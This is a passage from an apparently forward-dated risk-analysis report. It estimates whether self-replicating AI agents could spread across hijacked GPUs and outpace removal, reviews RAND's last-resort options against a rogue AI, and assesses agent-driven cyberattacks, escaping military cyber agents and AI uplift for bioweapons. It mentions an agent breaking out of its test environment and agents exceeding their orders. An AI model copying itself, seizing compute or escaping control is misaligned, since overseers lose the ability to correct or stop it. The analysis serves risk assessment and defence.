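The most common technical objection is that a capable AI needs expensive hardware, while a traditional worm can run on almost any computer. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that far fewer people can run a model like Claude Mythos than could download it. Developers can also cut off agents that use a commercial model through an account.

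Rohlf, a security researcher, made a broader version of this case in October 2024. He argued that agents would need computing power, storage and money, and that they usually couldn't study a distant system closely enough to find a way in. Internet worms had also become rarer since the 2010s, partly because companies fixed flaws faster and the internet had become more varied. Rohlf concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

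Rohlf's claim that no existing model could break into systems in real time is now out of date, because open-weight models have since done so in both experiments, at least against easy targets. Rohlf was right that an agent breaking out of its own test environment was the more immediate concern, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

Hardware costs depend heavily on the model. Palisade reports that Qwen3.6-27B runs on one data-centre GPU, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent, so a thousand copies would cost $24,000–48,000 a day. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would cover the rent for those thousand copies for three and a half to seven months. The agents would still have to collect the ransom and find companies willing to rent to them, and a large customer with no real identity would attract attention.

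Hijacked machines cost the agents nothing. A rough estimate of how many could run a capable model can start from NVIDIA's sales:

- Over four financial years, NVIDIA sold about $472 billion of data-centre products.
- Recent chips cost roughly $25,000–40,000 each, so this would buy 12–19 million of them.

Guan and colleagues estimate that there are 15–20 million of these chips, most with enough memory for a single one to run their worm's model. Some of the sales were of other equipment, so 15 million is a round number on the high side.

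Nobody knows what share of these chips agents could hijack, so the table uses two invented shares. The last row is for a hypothetical model with a terabyte of files that would need two full eight-GPU servers.

| Model | GPUs per copy | Copies on 1% of the chips | Copies on 0.01% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm's model | 1 | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | 75,000 | 750 |
| A one-terabyte model | 16 | 9,400 | 94 |

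Even the smallest share would support more than a thousand copies of a small model. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario with about 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026. At one GPU each, they would need 0.7% of the chips. But most data-centre GPUs belong to organisations with security staff, and many of these GPUs aren't directly reachable from the open internet.

Machines without a GPU, such as cameras, could also be infected, since they can send their requests to a machine that has one. In Guan and colleagues' trials, each older GPU could handle about three requests at once and each newer one about six. But an infected camera that depends on a remote GPU can't plan anything once it loses access to that GPU, so defenders could stop the attacks by clearing the GPU servers first, even if they never found every camera.

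That advantage will shrink if good models can run on ordinary hardware. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. Anthropic's small model, which got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, is an early step toward that.

The computing objection is therefore strong against a worldwide population of the most capable models, but much weaker against small open-weight models, which can already break into poorly protected machines. Cutting off accounts doesn't help against a model that runs on stolen hardware. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most of the safeguards Amodei proposes have the same weakness, because they assume that attackers don't have the model's files.

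### Would copies outpace removals?

Neither experiment measured how quickly people would remove the copies, because nobody tried to remove them. But Guan and colleagues' results give a rough figure for the other factor in growth, the number of new copies each copy makes.

The worm spread from one machine to about half the network in five days, at a fairly steady pace. On average, about nine copies were running, and together they produced about 16 more, so each copy made about 0.36 new copies per day (16 ÷ (9 × 5)). To stop this growth, defenders would have to remove more than a third of the copies every day.

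Real networks have fewer weak machines. Suppose that a copy spends as long on a secure machine as on a weak one, so that its rate of spread falls in proportion to the share of weak machines:

| Share of machines as weak as those in the test | New copies per copy per day | Average life of a copy that would keep the population steady |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 2.8 days |
| 28% | 0.10 | 10 days |
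| 10% | 0.036 | 28 days |
| 1% | 0.0036 | 9 months |

Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect a break-in. If copies of the worm lasted that long on average, it would die out unless more than about 28% of the machines it attacked were as vulnerable as those in the test. Few well-run companies would have so many vulnerable machines, though some neglected networks might.

This calculation probably underestimates the worm in some ways. An agent would spend less time on a secure machine before giving up than on a weak one it could break into, and a better model would work faster. The ten-day figure also comes from companies, while the owner of an old router may never check it for intruders. But the calculation also ignores the shortage of GPUs, and a stolen GPU running day and night is easier to notice than a stolen password.

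Palisade is more pessimistic about defence. In its tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, much less than the ten days that detection takes. But a population that started with one copy and doubled every hour would need more than 17 billion machines within 34 hours, so copying speed can't limit growth for long. The supply of powerful, poorly secured machines matters much more.

Defenders can reduce that supply without waiting for AI-specific tools. Guan and colleagues recommend checking every request for access and dividing networks into sections so that one infected machine can't reach all the others. Security experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, similarly argue that long-established security measures can largely control the threat.

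Removing every copy would be much harder than stopping the growth. A surviving copy can infect a cleaned machine again, perhaps through a different flaw. Lawfare compares police action against cybercriminals' networks to mowing the lawn, because the networks soon return. With models like those in the experiments, the most likely outcome is a population of copies that survives on badly maintained machines and shrinks whenever defenders try to remove it. A much larger population would require a better model that runs on common hardware, or a flaw in software that a great many organisations use.

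### Last resorts

Governments have few good options if they cannot remove a rogue AI by ordinary means. In a study for the American research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. The study assumes an extreme case, where an AI has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the US government and the welfare of humanity.

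The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 of them to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can know how well it would work, because buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts it to a tenth. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

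Another option is to shut down the internet, but no single government or company controls it. The United States would need control of most of the large companies that carry the world's traffic, and many of them are foreign. It has more influence over the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are American. Without those servers, most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it.

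Any of these shutdowns would cause enormous economic harm and could interrupt power, payments and emergency services. They would also leave the copies in place, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs, some to compete with the rogue AI for computing power and others to find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this the most promising of the three because the defenders' programs could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take whatever machines it could find. But the option is highly speculative, and a program with enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

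Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should agree on plans before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. These would be the natural first response to the smaller populations of agents that the 2026 experiments make plausible, so the finding about reliability doesn't apply to those populations.

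Governments would also need to know what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn until the second round, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because other countries' responses would depend on it.

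Mistakenly shutting down the internet for a long time at that stage would do far more harm than agents that had only stolen computing power.

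## Whether a cyberattack by agents could cripple a country

In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked about 27 public bodies. In 2026 companies in Japan reported 2,094 breaches in six and a half months, and the government responded by preparing new security measures. Whether a cyberattack becomes a national emergency depends less on the number of break-ins than on which systems stop, how long they are down, and whether people can manage without them.

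The economic loss follows from the first two:

share of yearly output lost = share of the economy that stops × days ÷ 365

The table shows how long a stoppage would have to last to reach the two economic thresholds.

| Share of the economy that stops | Days to lose 5% of a country's yearly output | Days to lose a tenth of the world's yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 183 | 365 |
| 25% | 73 | 146 |
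| 50% | 37 | 73 |

Actual losses may be smaller, because firms catch up on some work later, or larger, because supplies run out. Either way, a country would have to lose a quarter of its economic output for more than two months to reach the cost threshold. An attacker could reach the other country-scale threshold much sooner, by cutting most people off from an essential service for a week.

### Three attacks without AI agents

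On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers around the world and demanded payment. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted about a third of England's 236 hospital trusts. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and in five areas some emergency patients had to travel further for treatment. A security researcher stopped the spread the same day by triggering an off switch that the worm's code happened to contain, and the health service ended its emergency response after a week. The damage was avoidable, because Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but the affected hospitals had not installed it or were running versions of Windows too old to get it.

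NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), but it destroyed data permanently. It spread mainly from a Ukrainian accounting program. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's armed forces. Ukrainian banks, hospitals, airports and ministries lost the use of their computers, as did foreign companies with offices in the country. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while its staff handled cargo by hand. The recovery might have taken much longer, but one copy of some essential network records survived at Maersk's office in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline.

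The attack on Costa Rica began in April 2022, when a criminal gang called Conti broke into the finance ministry and then other public bodies. The government refused to pay a ransom, and President Rodrigo Chaves declared a state of emergency on 8 May, the day he took office. Officials had to collect taxes and clear imports without their usual systems, and the customs system came back only in late June. On 31 May a second gang attacked the agency that runs the public hospitals. Staff went back to paper records, and tens of thousands of patients had their appointments postponed. Paper forms and foreign help limited the harm, and the country still had electricity, water and telephones.

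Estimates of the two worms' worldwide costs are rough. A White House official put NotPetya's at about $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, put the combined cost at more than $14 billion, which implies about $4 billion for WannaCry. Estimates of losses to Costa Rica's importers and exporters ranged from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days.

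| Attack | Cost | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, worldwide | $4 billion | World output in 2017 | 0.005% |
| WannaCry, England's health service | £92 million | British output in 2017 | 0.004% |
| NotPetya, worldwide | $10 billion | World output in 2017 | 0.012% |
| NotPetya, if half the cost fell on Ukraine | $5 billion | Ukrainian output in 2017 | 4.5% |
| Costa Rica, first two days | $125 million | Costa Rican output in 2022 | 0.2% |
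| Costa Rica, if trade lost $38 million a day for 67 days | $2.5 billion | Costa Rican output in 2022 | 3.7% |

The two rows with an "if" are closer to upper limits than to estimates. Much of NotPetya's known cost fell on foreign companies such as Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and Costa Rica's traders lost less each day once customs officers switched to paper. Even so, both attacks approached the 5% threshold for a small or poor economy, though they fell far short of it for the world.

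### Office computers and power grids

None of the three attacks caused a long blackout. NotPetya hit office computers at Ukrainian power companies, but the electricity stayed on.

An office system consists mostly of data and software, so if an attacker wipes it and its backups, there is nothing to restore it from. A power grid still has its generators, cables and switches after its control computers fail, and engineers can often operate them by hand. Many machines also have mechanical or separate electronic protection that shuts them down before they damage themselves. Two power stations rarely have the same equipment, so an attacker who has learned to disrupt one may have to start again at the next.

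Ukraine's experience is the most extensive test so far of whether a cyberattack can cripple a country. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers, and crews drove to the substations and restored it within six hours. A year later, an attack on Kyiv's grid caused an outage that lasted about an hour.

An attack on office computers can stop a physical service. In May 2021 criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The pipeline was undamaged, but the company shut it down as a precaution and kept it shut for almost six days. Drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

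An outage would last much longer if:

- **The attack destroyed equipment.** Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a replacement can take a year or more.
- **The attackers stayed inside.** Engineers who restore a system on Monday would lose it again on Tuesday.
- **Many operators failed together.** Companies lend each other crews and spare parts after a storm, but not if they all need them at once.
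- **The services needed each other.** Telephone networks need electricity, and engineers need telephones to restart a grid.
- **Nobody could work by hand.** Dubber and Lazar write that existing infrastructure often lacks manual controls, because of their cost or because operators trust their outer defences too much.

Agents could make the second and third more likely. Skilled people need a long time to study each site's equipment, and that delay has protected power grids as much as any firewall. A government with a dozen such specialists can prepare a few attacks a year, but one with thousands of capable agents might prepare hundreds and keep updating them as defenders respond. Nobody has publicly shown that agents can prepare such attacks on real control systems, and destroying equipment would be even harder.

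### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, the clearest sign that criminals have begun to use agents on a large scale. It explained that attackers were combining tools made for testing a company's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said the attackers relied on known weaknesses and that their software gave a typical attacker no new ability.

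The agency's finding that good security practice would have prevented nearly all these attacks is reassuring, because it means that well-known and fairly cheap defences still work. But most organisations that lack these defences have had years to put them in place, and WannaCry's victims had not installed a free update that had been available for two months.

Japan has the most striking numbers. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts September's total at 303, so the daily rate rose fivefold, to 52. The 2,094 incidents reported since April exposed about 260 million personal records, twice Japan's population, because many people lost data more than once. The count excludes banks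 and telephone companies. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 12 October the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space".

Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's figures don't show how many. The regulator also counts reports rather than attacks, so one attack on a shared supplier can produce a report from each of its customers. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) cites a private survey in which breaches at such suppliers rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November. One of them, at the online marketing company Plaid, affected about 2,200 companies, more than the number of breaches the regulator recorded in the previous half-year.

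This is another example of the supplier problem, and it shows how quickly a single break-in can reach a large part of an economy. But the attackers copied data, and a company can keep serving customers after that. If they had wiped the systems of 2,200 companies instead, the result would have looked more like NotPetya.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. (A presidential order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The attacks don't involve superintelligence.) "Critical infrastructure" here includes government and law enforcement, so the warning isn't evidence that anyone has broken into a power station's control systems. The automated attacks that the FBI describes end in data theft. The FBI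 named no victims, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Several US government systems had also failed in the preceding weeks, but officials blamed most of the failures on technical faults.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. It also reports that one of the free tools behind the warning came out in July, that attackers were misusing it within weeks, and that it disappeared from its download site on 8 October. By late November an internet search had found 8,427 installations, about 90% of which first appeared after the tool was gone from the site. Some belong to researchers and company testers, but removing the tool from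 one website did little to stop its spread.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October thieves stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. US authorities blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves spent five months getting into employees' computers and used one of Binance's internal AI tools in the process.

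The exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance afterwards that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Zhao has an obvious reason to blame AI rather than poor security. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagrees with him, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool and that no other step needed an AI model.

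Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, takes a middle position. He found no evidence that agents carried out the theft, but thinks its speed suggests that the thieves used AI to improve their methods. After the theft, the money moved to a new account every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thinks this was more likely the work of ordinary automation supervised by people than of an agent (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

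On this evidence, agents at most helped with a theft that skilled people could have carried out without them. Segal's point about the victim's tool matters more for a larger crisis, because companies are giving their own agents access to email, code and payments. An intruder who takes over such an agent gets that access too.

The theft also shows that a record-breaking crime can fall far short of a national emergency. It amounted to 0.005% of world output. Other companies froze between $2.5 billion and $3 billion of the money, and Binance covered its customers' losses from reserves and reopened within days. Stolen money also isn't lost output, since somebody still has it. A theft from a country's main payment system would be more dangerous, mostly because the operator might have to shut the system down while it worked out which records to trust.

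### Military cyber agents

Criminals need their victims to survive and pay, but governments sometimes want to cripple their targets, so Dubber and Lazar focus on military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks without human help. They argue that AI safety researchers have neglected these agents because they worry about superintelligence, and that experts on military ethics have done so because they worry about killer robots. Unlike a rogue robot, which runs out of fuel and ammunition, a rogue cyber agent can copy itself and keep operating.

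Their argument depends on six assumptions:

1. Somebody can combine existing AI tools into one agent that reliably carries out a whole attack.
2. Governments will build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of civilian harm gives them power over their rivals.
3. Fear of falling behind will lead governments to use the agents before testing them properly.
4. An agent will escape, or go further than its orders.
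5. Its copies will spread across the internet and replace any that people remove.
6. The infrastructure will have no adequate manual fallback.

The first has held up well. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar thought that AI could already do every stage of an attack except the last, in which an agent decides how to achieve its aim inside the victim's network and carries out that plan. They saw no public evidence of a complete military agent. A year later OpenAI's agents chose a target, broke in and looked for what they needed without instructions, although they were not trying to shut anything down.

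The third and fourth are more doubtful. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a small country might want a "cyber dead hand", which would strike back automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. But a weapon that spreads by itself can also hit its owner, as NotPetya did when it damaged Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. That risk gives governments good reason to keep people in charge, though a government that is losing a war may care less about it.

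The fifth faces the same obstacles as any self-spreading agents, mainly the shortage of suitable computers. Dubber and Lazar admit that splitting a model across many machines would make it slow, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that the need for computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". That need is much less of a limit for a government with its own data centres.

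Dubber and Lazar also answer three objections. They respond to the claim that agents are too fragile for real networks by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, which did great damage with no ability to adapt. The two worms are good evidence that spreading is easy but much weaker evidence about lasting damage, since most victims recovered within days or weeks. They respond to the objection that a large AI model would be easy to notice by citing breaches in which thieves copied hundreds of gigabytes without anyone raising the alarm in time. Finally, they doubt that a treaty would work, because governments can hide such weapons and leaked code spreads quickly.

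Dubber and Lazar call the result catastrophic, but they use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition, which has a fairly low threshold. Posner puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale. It killed roughly 230,000 people, about a fortieth of the 10 million deaths that would make a crisis pandemic-scale. Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how many people a rogue agent would kill or how long it would keep the power off.

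A simpler version of their argument requires only half the assumptions. A government that deliberately used such agents in a war would cripple its enemy if the agents worked, the government aimed them at infrastructure and the enemy couldn't cope without it. The agents wouldn't have to escape, spread by themselves or go into service too early. Such misuse is more likely than loss of control to cause a crisis in one country.

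### Does AI speed up repair as much as attack?

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access first to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

The record pace of software fixes continued into the autumn. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand fixes in October. Large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. As of 3 November, experts still had not seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws.

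Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks. The two findings are consistent because the new attacks exploited old weaknesses. AI has made it much faster to find and fix flaws, but systems stay vulnerable until someone installs the fixes. A hospital may first have to test an update on its medical equipment, and a factory may have to wait until it can stop the production line.

Suppose that attackers can't use a flaw until they learn about it from the published fix. With invented numbers:

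| | Days from the fix to the first attacks | Days from the fix to installation | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| AI helps only the attackers | 2 | 40 | 38 |
| AI also halves installation time | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| The update installs itself within a day | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, AI helps both sides, but the organisation is still worse off than before. The gap closes only in the last row. Many people's phones and web browsers already update automatically, while water plants' systems mostly don't. Automatic updates also carry a risk, since they let one bad update reach 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage.

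Attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders can, as the NCSC warns in *One does not simply defend agentically*. One reason is that an attacker whose agent crashes a hospital's server by mistake loses only that target and can try another, while a defender whose agent does the same has caused the harm the agent was supposed to prevent. Defenders will therefore usually want a person to approve what their agents do.

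There is very little evidence about whether AI shortens recovery after an attack. It should help with finding intruders, checking backups and rebuilding software, but it can't repair a substation on site or speed up the delivery of a new transformer. For the next few years, AI will therefore probably help attackers more than it helps the organisations people depend on most, though it may make large software companies safer.

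### One country

A cyberattack by AI agents could cause a country-scale crisis in a small country with weak defences. Two criminal gangs disrupted Costa Rica's taxes, trade and hospitals for weeks without AI agents. With enough competent agents, one gang could attack a country's payment system and electricity company at the same time, and if there were no fallbacks, a week's outage of either would be enough to cause a crisis on that scale. Gangs usually prefer money to chaos, but Conti, one of the two gangs, publicly called for the overthrow of Costa Rica's government when it refused to pay, so victims can't count on restraint.

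Large, rich countries are much harder to cripple. For the United States, 5% of yearly output is about $1.5 trillion, more than a hundred times the combined cost of WannaCry and NotPetya. The more realistic threshold is a week in which much of the population has no electricity, hospital care or payments. Attackers would probably have to prepare for months, strike many operators at once and keep interfering with repairs to cause this. A hostile government might manage it with agents within a few years, but it would have to accept the risk of war. The attacks of autumn 2026 show that attackers can get into many organisations, but they don't show that attackers can keep a large country's services down.

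### The whole world

Pandemic-scale harm is much more distant. To reach that threshold by cost, an attack would have to do more than 800 times the damage of the two 2017 worms. Even $900 billion, the top of the range implied by Amodei's warning, is less than a tenth of the threshold. By the arithmetic at the start, an attack that stopped a quarter of the world's economy would have to last almost five months, while governments and software companies around the world worked to end it.

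Attackers can reach organisations worldwide through a shared supplier, but the supplier can also start the repair by withdrawing the bad update for everyone, as CrowdStrike did with its own faulty update after 78 minutes. To prolong the damage, attackers would have to stop thousands of organisations with different equipment, backups and staff from recovering.

It would be even harder for a cyberattack to cause ten million extra deaths in a year, about as many as COVID-19 caused in 2021, its worst year. Local failures of hospitals and water supplies could kill many people, but they would have to continue for months in several of the most populous countries to kill ten million.

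This could change if agents learned to destroy grid equipment in many countries faster than factories could replace it, or if a cyberattack started a war between major powers. In the second case, the war itself would cause most of the deaths.

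## Whether agents could help cause a disease pandemic

A contagious disease can kill millions of people without further effort from whoever released it. Technicians can end a cyberattack by restoring the machines, but an outbreak keeps growing until people stop it or it runs out of people to infect. Disease is therefore the most direct way for AI to help cause as many deaths as COVID-19 did.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all the AI leaders it has asked in private say their biggest worry is a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely.

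### Five links in a chain

The scenario requires five things to happen, and an attacker who fails at any of them causes no pandemic.

| Link | What agents could change | What stays physical or human |
|---|---|---|
| A person wants to cause an epidemic | Very little | The decision |
| AI replaces the expertise they lack | A great deal | Judging whether the advice is right |
| The laboratory work succeeds | Planning, and finding out why an attempt failed | Premises, materials and skilled hands, or a robot |
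| They release the pathogen | Some planning | The act itself |
| The authorities fail to contain it | Little directly, though AI could help either side | Testing, treatment and people's behaviour |

AI could raise the risk of a pandemic by making just one of the necessary steps more likely to succeed. If it made successful laboratory work twice as likely and changed nothing else, the chance of completing all the steps would double. But doubling a very small chance still gives a small one, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

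### Good answers on a computer

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

AI also helps beginners answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high, which is still a large effect.

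None of these people had to touch anything, however, and a correct answer is only part of what a laboratory requires.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters turned off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, three of them core, that together imitate making a virus.

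Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On the one task where the researchers compared heavier and lighter AI users, the heavier users didn't do better.

The AI group did get further. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it succeeded at one of the tasks about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction (0.74 times) to a large increase (2.6 times).

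So few people finished the core tasks that the trial couldn't reliably detect moderate effects. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times out of three. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 AI but provides little evidence about a modest one.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But it was harder in others, because they couldn't study between sessions or ask anyone for help. They also had only 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work, whereas a determined person could spend a year on a real attempt.

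### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

Many people took the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In November 2026 researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. They found another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report what happened to the AI group on one of the core tasks, which began with a planning step that needs no practical skill:

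- **Started the task:** 60 people.
- **Chose the right materials:** 33.
- **Also chose the right method:** 29.
- **Succeeded:** 12.

Of the 60 people who started, 31 failed at the planning stage, often because the AI had given them wrong advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. At that rate, about 25 people would have succeeded if all 60 had started with a workable plan.

That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and it covers only one task. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Repeating the trial with current models would probably show a larger effect, but nobody can say how much larger without running it.

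### What the developers say

Anthropic grades its models by how much they could help with chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower grade could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher grade could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the lower grade, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, says the model still had several weaknesses that limit how well it can stand in for scarce experts.

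These are a company's judgments about its own products, but strict safeguards drive customers away, so it has some reason not to exaggerate the danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because too many of those blocked were harmless. It kept blocking virology requests.

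Other developers have less evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan such work more than a rival model did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says the results are not statistically significant.

Safeguards also work only while the developer controls the model, so they offer little protection once an open-weight model can give the same help.

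### Who has been asking

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support a weapons programme. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported research, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. Two of the cases involved toxins, which can't cause a pandemic because they don't spread from person to person.

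The safeguards had mixed results. One researcher planned risky experiments with Claude for weeks, but the filters on the stronger models left the researcher with only the weakest ones, which Anthropic thinks provided little more than clerical help. In another case, the filter blocked a request for help writing a funding application for risky virus research. The request came through a service that resold access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and sent the questions Claude refused to a competitor's model. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because the filters weren't designed for them.

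Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". The cases do suggest that established scientists might benefit from AI first. These scientists already had training, colleagues and laboratories, so AI had fewer gaps to fill than it would for a lone beginner. The cases also show that intent is hard to recognise, since the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon.

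### Do skill and access still protect us?

Quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons"). The trial partly supports this view. More than nine out of ten novices failed even with a free laboratory, and a real attacker would first have to find premises and materials without attracting attention.

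Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "practical skill" covers very different abilities. A beginner can learn basic techniques in weeks, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest route to harm requires only the basics. Many people have basic laboratory skills, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

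Many people already have the basic skills, so inexperience is not a protection to rely on. But almost none of them has tried to start an epidemic, so much of the protection seems to come from lack of intent, which weakens the claim that AI makes the difference. AI matters most for the few who do want to start one and lack something it can supply. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that models can already guide such people. The trial suggests that even when a model can give guidance, a beginner may not succeed with it.

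Unlike chatbots, agents could weaken the practical barrier by operating equipment. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to complete a routine procedure. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made another routine procedure 79 times as efficient. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that agents combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that tests of either alone would miss.

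An attacker could outsource some of the remaining work, since companies make genetic material to order and run experiments for customers. This would give the supplier a chance to notice a dangerous request. But suppliers' checks will have to improve, because agents beat the median expert on test tasks that included evading them, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

So far, automation has covered single steps in properly run laboratories. Somebody still has to load the robot and deal with problems, and a rented laboratory has staff who may ask questions. For the next few years, automation will probably help a group that already has a laboratory much more than someone without one.

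### What forecasters expect

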